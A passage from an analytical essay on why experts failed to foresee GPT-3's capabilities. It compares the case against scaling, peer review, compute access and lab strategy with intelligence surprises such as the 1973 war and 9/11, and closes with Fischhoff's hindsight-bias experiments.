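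None of these sources calls the spending error mirror imaging, and the label may not fit. Forecasters who expect little from larger models will also expect companies to spend little on them, in which case the underlying mistake is about technology. Asking people how much companies would spend *if* larger models kept improving could separate the two explanations. A low answer would suggest mirror imaging. The mirror-imaging diagnosis would fail if the tournament's written arguments showed that participants mostly expected the returns from larger models to run out.

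### The Israeli concept of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, during the fast of Yom Kippur. The following month the Israeli government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. The commission was to examine the intelligence available before the war, how officials had analysed it, and how ready the army had been, according to the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Agranat Committee*.

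The Agranat Commission (1974) gave three reasons why the intelligence evaluation had failed. The first was the evaluators' "obdurate adherence" to what Israelis called the conception. Under this conception, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. War therefore seemed unlikely on either front as long as Egypt was short of suitable aircraft.

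The concept included the belief that Egypt could not cope with the Israeli air force without strong air power of its own. President Sadat planned to hold off Israeli aircraft over the battlefield with Soviet surface-to-air missiles, so Egypt's shortage of aircraft no longer ruled out an attack. The commission concluded that the concept had become obsolete.

Mirror imaging also occurred in 1973. CIA analysts largely shared the Israeli view, and they also reasoned that a shrewd ruler would not start a war he knew he would lose badly. But according to Davis, Sadat was convinced that he would lose power if he did not risk a war, and he hoped that fighting would restart negotiations over the Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967.

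The assumption lasted because each new piece of evidence had an innocent explanation. The CIA analysts knew that both armies were mobilizing, but interpreted this as training or a precaution against an Israeli attack. Ten years later, their supervisor told Davis that the team had decided not to panic until it saw "X". When X happened, the analysts waited for Y, and then for Z. By the time they saw Z, the war had begun. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that people in Israel believed so strongly that war was unlikely and victory would be easy that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

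The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that documents from the period disprove the commission's account, and emphasizes a political plan called "the Scenario". Under this plan, Israel would quickly stop the invaders and counterattack while the United States delayed any ceasefire resolution at the United Nations. The article also reports that one member of the commission, hours before he agreed to serve, asked confidants of Prime Minister Golda Meir whether she would make him a minister.

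Not all Israeli leaders ruled out fighting. The Israeli State Archives' *December 1972* describes a meeting at which the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, said that Egypt planned to renew hostilities early in 1973, although he expected local shooting along the Suez Canal and not a full war. The commission's diagnosis would be much weaker if records showed that leaders had expected a full-scale war in October and had chosen to let the enemy attack first. Even then, they would have been relying on a mistaken assumption about how quickly their army would win.

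A similar failure happened fifty years later. Stein (2024) writes in *Bringing Politics Back In* that Israeli intelligence obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan in April 2022, but senior officers judged it beyond Hamas's ability. In the following year, soldiers watching the Gaza border reported that Hamas was practising for such an attack. Their superiors dismissed the activity as exercises or preparation for small raids until Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Researchers who read the GPT-2 paper and thought its idea impractical were in a similar position to the officers who read the attack plan and thought Hamas couldn't carry it out.

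### The case against scaling

The belief that made GPT-3 seem impossible is reconstructed below from several critics' arguments, because machine learning had no official concept and no single document sets the belief out. Few researchers would have accepted every part of it.

1. Competence in language requires at least one of the following: linguistic structure built into the system, experience of the world that words refer to (known as grounding), or learning algorithms that nobody has yet invented.
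2. Training a network to predict text supplies none of these.
3. Larger text predictors will therefore stall before they become competent.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Critics with incompatible theories of language could all reach the same forecast, because they don't have to agree about which ingredient is missing.

The argument for built-in structure goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with some of it. A network without built-in structure might learn shortcuts instead, and there was good evidence that networks did. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested BERT, which scored well on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor"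 and "The doctor paid the actor", in which the sentences share words but the second does not follow from the first. BERT got fewer than one in five of these pairs right, much worse than guessing.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most careful argument from grounding in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. A model trained only on text has access to the expressions but not the intentions. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send messages through an undersea cable, and a highly intelligent octopus listens in. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them in everyday conversation. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how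 to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and it can't work out what to say from the earlier messages.

Bender and Koller's argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the size of the model. An objection to one network's errors no longer applies once someone builds a better network. But they argued that more text of the same kind could improve the imitation indefinitely without connecting a single word to the thing it refers to, though they did not say such models would be useless.

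Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the algorithms themselves were inadequate. In a January 2020 essay, he showed that GPT-2 often failed to continue simple stories sensibly, including one about dropping matches on logs in a fireplace. He thought it had learned which words go together without forming a model of the events they describe. He proposed combining neural networks with explicit representations of knowledge and reasoning.

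nost (2021), a pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner, raised a different objection in the draft *larger language models may disappoint you*. Nost agreed with the enthusiasts that larger models will keep predicting text better, that the improvement might continue indefinitely, and that a perfect text predictor would have a large share of all human abilities, but argued that none of this shows how soon those abilities will arrive. The scaling curves matter a great deal if a noticeably smarter model takes ten times as much computation, but are irrelevant if it takes 10^100 times as much. Nost pointed out that the enthusiasts' case for expecting the abilities soon rested mostly on a single comparison, between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

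### Which premises later evidence has damaged

The claim that language competence needs built-in linguistic structure has fared worst. Models now write grammatical text in many languages without anyone having programmed in the grammar, which shows that engineers with enough text can do without that structure. Chomsky's point about children is less affected. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, and a method that needs a thousand times more language than a child may be weak evidence about how children learn.

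The grounding premise has failed as a forecast about behavior. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the islander's question about the bear and got nonsense. When Gwern gave GPT-3 the same question in 2020, some of the answers were sensible. A defender can reply that GPT-3 was trained on many passages about bears, which the octopus lacked. But if that explains the result, text contains much more of what people know about the world than the thought experiment allowed for.

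Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The model never saw a board, but they could still read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. The result refutes the general claim that a network trained only on sequences can't learn about what produced them. It doesn't show that a text model represents bears and sticks in the same way, because Othello is a tiny world with exact rules.

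Researchers still dispute whether any of this amounts to *meaning* in Bender and Koller's sense. Newer models are not a clean test, because companies also train them on images and human judgments.

The claim that new algorithms were needed has held up best. OpenAI needed people's ratings to turn its text predictors into ChatGPT, and from 2024 companies improved models' mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Critics can fairly say that prediction alone was not enough for these results. But reinforcement learning is decades old, and the companies applied it to networks that already had general abilities from predicting text.

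The second premise, that text prediction supplies none of the missing ingredients, was probably the weakest. Bender and Koller argued for it, but others often took it for granted. People who know grammar and have lived in the world wrote nearly all of the training text, and a model can recover some of what they knew.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

In May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural-language processing (NLP) about scaling. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those eligible. Nearly three quarters were academics, and many had found the survey through Twitter.

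Only 17 percent of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, they guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree, the largest gap on any question in the survey.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% |
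| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 50% |
| Some important problems will need strong assumptions designed by experts | 51% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| A model that also had images or other data could do so | 67% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% |

A researcher could expect enormous progress and still reject the statement about scaling, because it claimed that existing techniques would solve every important problem. 57 percent of respondents thought that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. The survey also came too late to show what people believed before GPT-3.

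The answers fit the reconstructed argument. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether language needs built-in structure and whether text alone could produce understanding, but 83 percent rejected the strong claim for scaling. The field had no agreed theory comparable to the Israeli concept. Researchers came closer to sharing a conclusion, which they supported for different reasons.

Researchers' wrong guesses about their colleagues' views further weaken the comparison with 1973. Israeli intelligence officers knew that their view was the official one, but many language researchers seem to have thought that about half of their colleagues believed in scaling. Doubters may therefore have felt they were thinking independently when they actually held the majority view, and people tend to examine a view harder when they know most others share it. This is speculation, since Michael and colleagues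 did not ask anyone how closely they had examined their beliefs. A survey from 2018 or 2019 showing that a large minority expected scaling to produce general models would count against the whole diagnosis.

### GPT-3 as a disappointment

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without a blog post or a publicity campaign. Gwern wrote that the paper met with "remarkably little interest from researchers", and that the public began to notice only after OpenAI let some people try the model. Gwern also thought that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed in scaling as OpenAI did, and so doubted that either would invest heavily in larger models.

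Nost wrote a critical review that summer, calling GPT-3 a "disappointing paper". The main complaint was that GPT-3 did only about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT model 500 times smaller. Nost had also found in practice that spending a few days preparing labelled examples gave better results than using a model without them. On several tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3's scores in the paper's graphs seemed to level off well below the fine-tuned scores. Nost concluded that users would always prefer fine-tuning.

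Other readers interpreted the same graphs differently. One pointed out that GPT-3 had made sudden gains on several tasks where smaller models had barely improved, including arithmetic, and suggested that larger models might do the same on the tasks that now looked flat. Nost thought this was a fair point, checked the graphs again, and decided that most of the jumps were noise. Both readings were reasonable, because many of the test sets were small and the paper compared only eight model sizes.

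Nost is an awkward example of a sceptic, having been deeply impressed by GPT-2. In the 2021 draft, nost explained that the disappointment was with the paper, not the model, because the paper's tests could hide how capable the model was. Nost argued that prompts with a few examples were a poor way to measure a model's abilities, since a low score might mean only that the model had failed to identify the task. A larger model might also score higher because it was better at identifying the task, without being any better at performing it.

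This criticism of the measurements was sound, but it undervalued the convenience of needing no measurements or training data. Nost compared GPT-3 with a specialist's best tool for each task, as researchers had done for years, and by that standard GPT-3 was unremarkable. The comparison assumes that the user knows the task in advance and is willing to spend days preparing for it. Most people who later used ChatGPT would not have spent days preparing for a task such as rewriting a letter.

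The enthusiasts also had a blind spot. They relied mostly on prompts and personal impressions, although training the model further on a task would have been a fairer test of what it knew. As far as the blogger nostalgebraist knew, nobody had published such a test for a model as large as GPT-3.

### When caution becomes failure

Experts can't start from nothing every time they see a new result. Davis defended "mind-set", an expert's settled picture of how things usually work, because it produces the right answer most of the time. He compared analysis by mind-set to nuclear power plants, which are excellent for production "in between meltdowns". He also described a "paradox of expertise", in which the people who know the most about a subject have the most to unlearn when it changes.

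Being wrong about GPT-3 doesn't show that somebody reasoned badly, since sceptics of AI had been right about most of the big promises since the 1950s. Davis suggested that managers ask their analysts what new evidence would make them change their key assumptions, and then have them review the existing evidence as though those assumptions had already changed. A sceptic who can answer that question knows what evidence should change their mind, unlike the supervisor who kept waiting for the next sign in 1973.

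Bender and Koller partly passed this test. They published specific questions that GPT-2 could not answer, so anyone could try them on a later model. But their main claim was that no text-only system could learn meaning. Because no answers, however good, could refute that claim, it predicted very little about how useful such systems would become. The claim may be sound as philosophy, but it was a mistake to use it as a forecast and infer that a system without understanding would be unable to do the work.

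Critics who set new tests after a model passes the old ones are harder to judge. When GPT-3 could handle many of the simple stories that GPT-2 had got wrong, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found others that it failed on. In one, a person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the person then died. Finding new failures is ordinary science, and it produced useful information about the model. It repeats the pattern of 1973 only if the critic's confidence stays the same after each test the model passes. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it has, because both critics and enthusiasts rarely publish probabilities.

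How much caution is appropriate also depends on the consequences of being wrong. In June 1943 the British Defence Committee approved the bombing of Peenemünde and began preparing for rocket attacks, although Cherwell had not changed his mind and the scientists were still arguing about the fuel. A university researcher in 2019 who doubted scaling risked little more than a few years on the wrong project. A government relying on that researcher's opinion had much more at stake, and could have planned for a general model without believing that one was likely.

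Nost's draft is a fairly good example of skepticism. In it, nost breaks the enthusiasts' argument into steps and rejects a specific one. A March 2021 paper found a better way to test GPT models, which made them competitive with BERT models of similar size. After learning of it, nost added a dated note to the draft admitting that an earlier claim had been wrong. But the draft's main prediction has held up poorly. Nost expected larger models to be useful but "banal", with no kind of intelligence that GPT-3 lacked, and thought that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Their successors, with the help of reinforcement learning, have since proved theorems that mathematicians could not.

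## How organizations filtered the evidence

Evidence can also fail to reach the people who need it, whatever those people believe. Organizational filtering is the loss or weakening of evidence within an institution because of its incentives, procedures and hierarchy. An organization may never look for the evidence, or someone may find it and not pass it on. The evidence may weaken on the way up, as each person who summarizes it leaves out a worrying guess. Or it may arrive intact, but nobody acts on it.

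Filtering is easy to confuse with a shared assumption, because people who think something is impossible rarely forward reports of it. If a new decision maker with no preconceptions would have received the same limited evidence and been just as surprised, the organization was filtering.

### The barriers before 11 September 2001

Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise of the September 11 attacks partly on legal and cultural barriers that kept American intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing information in time. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), from the official inquiry, gives the details, which include examples of all four kinds of filtering.

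In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Malaysia, and knew he had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The two men lived in San Diego under their own names, and the CIA did not get them onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001, weeks before they boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon.

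The FBI then began looking for Mihdhar, but rules known as "the wall" hindered the search. They limited what intelligence investigators could share with criminal investigators, to keep prosecutors from using intelligence wiretaps to avoid the normal warrant requirements. A criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search, and headquarters refused, although the commission found that the rules would have allowed him to help. FBI staff had come to believe the rules were stricter than they were, so the rules blocked more cooperation than intended.

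The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon, so it had no list of signs to look for. In August 2001 FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the case agent suspected of planning to hijack a plane. FBI headquarters left out that suspicion when it told other agencies about the arrest. The CIA's director heard about Moussaoui in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but took no action because he saw no link to al-Qaeda.

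The commission thought the agencies might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi with more effort, though it couldn't say whether that would have stopped the attacks. Still, one agency had two names that another needed. Machine learning had nothing that definite, and it is a loose collection of companies, universities and conferences with no chain of command, so applying the idea of filtering to it takes more guesswork.

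### What novelty-based review rewards

Machine learning researchers build their careers largely on papers at a few conferences, where anonymous reviewers judge submissions partly on originality. Scaling does badly on originality because it keeps the method much the same. A doctoral student could reasonably expect more credit for a new design that raised a score by one point than for running an old design at ten times the size. If so, the main harm is in the experiments that nobody ran, which don't appear in the reviews.

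The public reviews of the GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, are more favorable than this theory would predict. One of the four reviewers called the result "unforeseen" and recommended the paper for the best paper award. Another thought that either large models could reason surprisingly well after "crunching data" or the field's tests needed replacing. The most critical reviewer complained of "a lack of scientific contributions", because the only difference from GPT-2 was scale, and found the improvements "not that surprising" given the extra data and computation. The same reviewer also asked what were probably the two most useful questions, whether better text prediction implied numerical reasoning and what would happen with a thousand times as many parameters.

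The official summary of the NeurIPS reviews of Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper described the paper's scientific insights as limited and its contribution as "largely engineering", but recommended accepting it for the strength of its experiments. The conference then gave it one of its Outstanding Paper awards. Reviewers did apply a novelty standard to GPT-3, but this did not hurt the paper.

That is weak evidence about how reviewers treated scaling earlier, because they were writing in the summer of 2020, when GPT-3 was already becoming famous, and the critical reviewer complained about the media coverage. Better evidence comes from the year before, when *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) described how Google split a network too big for one chip across several. In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for the paper (2019), one reviewer found few surprising conceptual insights in the method,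 "but in this case that is a good thing", because it was simple and worked. ICLR, another leading conference, accepted *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* for its 2020 meeting. That paper fitted a formula relating a network's error to its size and the amount of data, much as Kaplan and colleagues did.

However, one of these papers introduced a new training technique and the other a new formula. Their acceptance shows that reviewers would accept research about scaling, but not that they would accept a paper whose only contribution was a larger model. The record also omits any scaling papers that NeurIPS rejected, because for those years it published reviews only of accepted papers.

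ICLR apparently rejected the sentiment-neuron paper that Radford and colleagues submitted to its 2018 meeting, since researchers still cite it as a preprint (a paper posted online without review). One rejection proves little, and the paper had weaknesses that any reviewer might have raised. Because ICLR also publishes reviews of rejected papers, a stronger test would compare the scores its reviewers gave to scaling papers and to new designs between 2017 and 2020. If papers with similar gains received similar scores, the case against peer review would mostly fail.

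Anyone could read the main warnings, whatever reviewers thought of them. OpenAI put the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers on its own website, and Kaplan and colleagues posted theirs as a preprint, as Hestness and colleagues had done in 2017. But novelty-based review could still affect which experiments people chose to do next and how impressed they were by the results.

The same standard appeared outside peer review. In *GPT-3*, the critical essay from summer 2020, nost called GPT-2 arguably a fundamental advance because it showed the power of much larger models before people knew about it. Since everyone now knew, GPT-3 was "the furthest thing from a fundamental advance". Novelty is a sensible basis for crediting ideas but a poor one for judging consequences, because a system built on a known idea can still be far more powerful than its predecessor.

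### Underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that his colleagues often overstated the failures of language systems. He thought they usually meant well and were trying to counter commercial hype, but the literature ended up full of misleading claims about what the best systems could not do.

One of Bowman's main examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading comprehension test. A passage about the quarterback John Elway gained a sentence about a made-up quarterback with a different number in a different game, and a system that had answered correctly now gave the made-up name. Across 16 systems, the average score fell from 75 to 36. The result was sound for systems of that time, but Bowman complained that researchers went on citing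 it for years as evidence about current systems, although newer models such as BERT lost much less on the same test.

This is the third kind of filtering seen before September 11, in which a finding changes as people pass it on, as when the FBI's message left out a suspicion. Because citations to Jia and Liang left out the date, a reader who relied on summaries would have concluded that language models were as easily fooled in 2020 as in 2017.

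Evidence can go out of date without anyone being careless. Bender and Koller's paper, which included GPT-2's nonsensical answers about the bear, appeared at a conference in July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper. Publication takes months, so in a fast-moving field a paper about the best available model may describe the second best by the time people read it. Older models are also cheaper to test, and the newest may not be available at all. Outdated reports of success, like those of failure, usually understate what current systems can do, so the delay leads readers to underestimate them.

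Bowman worried that underclaiming would damage researchers' credibility when they warned about real harms, and would leave society unprepared for large advances. His paper came out too late to help anyone foresee GPT-3. His argument also doesn't establish that underclaiming caused the surprise, because some reports of failure were up to date. BERT was only months old when McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that it relied on shortcuts. That explanation would be weaker if experts who tested the newest models themselves were just as doubtful as those who relied on the literature.

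### Who could afford the test

One reviewer of Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper noted that the work would be virtually impossible for all but a few major players to reproduce. At the time, the US National Science Foundation capped its small computer-science grants at $500,000 over three years. Training GPT-3, at about $5 million, would have taken all the money from ten such grants, leaving nothing for salaries. The paper had 31 authors, more people than most university laboratories employ.

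Universities could still afford experiments at the scale of GPT-2. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained a model of the same size for about $25,000. They built it to write and detect fake news, and trained it only on news articles. The same money would have paid for a study of whether larger models learn more from examples in the prompt.

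Outsiders could have tested few-shot learning without training a model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, and it ran on a single good graphics card. Nobody published such a test in the six months before the GPT-3 paper, which suggests that outsiders lacked interest more than money. But GPT-2 might have been too small to show anything, in which case only a much larger model could have settled the question.

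Governments had machines big enough for that. Summit, a supercomputer at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, had 27,648 graphics processors. GPT-3 needed about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, and a common estimate of its cost assumes that each processor of this type manages 28 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed the calculation is

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (27,648 × 2.8 × 10^13) ≈ 406,000 seconds

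or a little under five days. Real training would have taken longer, since thousands of processors waste time waiting for each other, but probably weeks and not years.

Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that nearly all the deep-learning research on the Summit supercomputer in 2020 seemed to concern materials science and biology. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that the owners of supercomputers would reserve them for more prestigious work, such as physics simulations, and that AI researchers would have to wait until the necessary power became affordable. If Moravec's explanation applies to Summit, public institutions failed to look for the evidence partly because of how they allocated computing time, not only because of cost. A record of serious proposals to train a large language model on Summit, rejected on their merits, would confirm the filtering. If nobody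 submitted such a proposal, researchers' own doubts would be the better explanation.

### OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind

Companies had fewer excuses. Google had more money and computing power than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the network design that the GPT models use. It also had two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. In 2020, Gwern proposed an explanation for why neither had built GPT-3, based on their publications and researchers' public remarks.

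In this account, OpenAI was making a start-up's bet that simple networks would become generally capable if they were large enough. It had no rich parent company and could not beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own methods, so it had little to lose. Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculative models, and paid for large ones mainly when it hoped to use them in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by working out the brain's components one at a time and then enlarging each one. Gwern predicted that competitors would be "too hidebound and deeply philosophically wrong to ever admit fault" before it was too late.

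OpenAI's staff have partly confirmed Gwern's account of their laboratory. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, saying that the ideas for deep learning already existed and that what was missing was the conviction that they would work with enough data and computation. But Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, recalled that before the Dota 2 project some colleagues thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end. Greg Brockman, also a founder, said of that project, "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out". OpenAI was also less single-minded than Gwern suggests. As late as October 2019 it demonstrated a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, and it closed its robotics team only after GPT-3.

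The evidence from Google is less favourable to Gwern. Huang and colleagues opened their 2019 abstract by calling larger networks a known and effective way to improve quality on several tasks. They used their technique to train a translation model for about 100 languages with 6 billion parameters, four times as many as GPT-2. Google Brain clearly believed in scaling as an engineering method, though this paper fits Gwern's point that the lab scaled models with a product in mind.

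Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, is harder to fit into that account. Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues described it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. They asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 72 percent on the combined measure, compared with 86 percent for humans. Versions of the model that predicted text better received higher ratings, and the team concluded that improving prediction further might bring human-level scores within reach.

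Google did not let the public try Meena, citing the difficulty of making it safe and unbiased. It then built a much larger successor, LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed the company to release a demonstration, and that executives had refused because the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two researchers left in 2021 to start a chatbot company.

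| Model | Laboratory | Parameters | Announced | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | February 2019 | Full model in November 2019 |
| T5 | Google | 11 billion | October 2019 | At once |
| Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | January 2020 | Never |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | By application from June 2020 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | May 2021 | Limited trial in August 2022 |
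| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | Never |

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA on stage in 2021, so he knew about it. Google's leaders seem to have received the evidence and chosen not to act on it. They had a good reason to be cautious about releasing a chatbot, since in 2016 internet users had taught one of Microsoft's to post racist messages within a day. If internal records showed that executives thought LaMDA was useless, and not merely risky, their failure would be one of belief rather than caution.

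Google's caution also kept the public from trying Meena. People could read a paper about it, but that did not affect them the way using ChatGPT later affected millions of people, including many researchers. If Google had opened Meena to the public in early 2020, some of the change in expert opinion that the surveys recorded in 2023 might have come sooner. But Meena was weaker than ChatGPT and could equally have confirmed people's doubts.

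*The Scaling Hypothesis* records that by 26 October 2020 no other organization had published a comparable model with even a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), by Jack Rae and colleagues, DeepMind trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020. Gwern's prediction that rivals would not change their minds was therefore wrong almost immediately, but no outsider could have known because DeepMind waited a year to announce the model. The timing still fits the claim that DeepMind had not been betting on language models before GPT-3 appeared.

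A laboratory that depends on one idea can still filter evidence. With few sceptical managers to convince, it will quickly notice evidence in the idea's favour, but it may be slow to notice when the idea fails. People study OpenAI because its concentrated bet paid off. The American company Cycorp made an equally stubborn bet, writing down common-sense facts by hand from the 1980s onwards, and never produced anything like a general system.

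### DeepSeek and the distance to Washington

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The model reasoned through problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model of the time, and anyone could download it. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. American policymakers had assumed that export controls on advanced chips would keep Chinese companies well behind.

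Langan Riekhof and Lin write that DeepSeek's R1 shocked the policy community but not most AI researchers. Chinese progress had been visible in academic papers, patents and commercial activity, and according to a Hoover Institution summary, the signs were public for months. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024. Langan Riekhof and Lin think policymakers missed these signs because they seldom spoke with researchers in universities and industry, who had a more accurate picture.

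They also blame a failure of imagination. Observers assumed that better AI always needed better chips. DeepSeek's engineers instead wrote software that made the most of the chips they had, a practice that had gone out of fashion as computing power got cheaper every year. This second problem is a shared assumption, so it needs a different remedy. More meetings with researchers help only if the researchers don't hold the same assumption, or if officials believe them when they disagree.

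The evidence that researchers were not surprised is also weaker than it looks. The paper cites a discussion among Stanford academics published in February 2025, after the release, when hindsight bias would already have affected their views. Forecasts written in December 2024 would be far more convincing. If researchers' forecasts from that month were no better than officials', the filtering explanation would fail.

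Years earlier, in June 2019, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had testified before the House intelligence committee at a hearing about deepfakes and other manipulated media. OpenAI had presented GPT-2 largely as a possible tool for spam and fake news, so legislators had a reason to think of text generators as a disinformation problem. This was the kind of contact that Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend, but it covered a narrower subject than generality.

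### Was there a warning to filter?

These explanations assume that somebody had a warning. A rival explanation is that nobody did, so organizations had no warning to lose, soften or ignore. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives this view considerable support, despite Gwern's scorn for experts. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the model size they did. Half a year after GPT-3's release, almost no researcher would say publicly what a model ten or a hundred times larger could do.

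Gwern was surprised too, despite having read the scaling papers, working for no laboratory and having no reviewers to please. Organizational filtering can't explain why Gwern misjudged the public evidence, although it could explain why Gwern didn't see evidence that laboratories kept private.

In the same essay, Gwern calls the progress of the 2010s "easily predicted" for anyone who listened to a few believers such as Moravec and Sutskever. Moravec forecast in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s, but that forecast was about hardware and would have been little help in deciding whether a program trained to predict web pages could learn to translate. A general faith in larger networks is a reason to run an experiment, but it gives a minister little warning.

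The two explanations differ on who should have been surprised. If organizations were filtering a clear warning, the people closest to the evidence should have been least surprised, and surprise should have grown with distance from it. September 11 fits this pattern because one agency knew things that another did not. DeepSeek fits it if researchers really did see R1 coming. GPT-3 fits it poorly because OpenAI's own staff could not predict which abilities the model would have. Distance seems to matter more for ChatGPT, since by late 2022 researchers had been able to study GPT-3 for more than two years, while most governments had nobody who could test it.

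Dated forecasts from inside the laboratories would be the best evidence on this question. If messages from OpenAI or Google in 2018 and 2019 listed particular abilities and roughly when to expect them, a clear warning existed but did not reach outsiders. If staff were as vague in private as in public, the rival explanation, that no clear warning existed, is right about 2020. Unpublished experiments would also help, especially any early test of few-shot learning that a laboratory ran and shelved. On balance, the published record supports the rival explanation for GPT-3, but companies chose what to publish.

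## Whether the surprise could have been avoided

Experts might have worked out from public evidence that a general language model was likely, even if no organization held a clear warning. Many people now find it obvious that they should have, but anyone judging this today knows the outcome, and psychologists have measured how much such knowledge distorts judgment.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

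*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so the sentence was false for three of them.

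Students who had not been given a result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Those who read that the Gurkas had won gave the Gurkas 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent in the uninformed group. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

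Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won gave this fact 5.78. The uninformed group gave it 4.28, and students who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11.

In the second experiment, 80 students read the outcome and tried to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

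An investigator of the GPT-3 surprise is in much the same position as the students in the third experiment. The effect on relevance is probably the more dangerous, because it influences which old papers the investigator picks out as signals.

Fischhoff also calculated that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The factor ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and was larger for less likely outcomes. This allows a crude correction for hindsight. Suppose a researcher now thinks that a well-informed reader in early 2020 would have given generality a 40 percent chance, or odds of 2 to 3. Halving the odds gives 1 to 3, or 25 percent, and the full range of factors gives 16 to 36 percent. Students reading about an obscure war are a poor model for specialists who followed a field for years, so the exact numbers mean little. But a correction of this size would rule out the claim that everyone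 should have known, while still leaving the event foreseeable.

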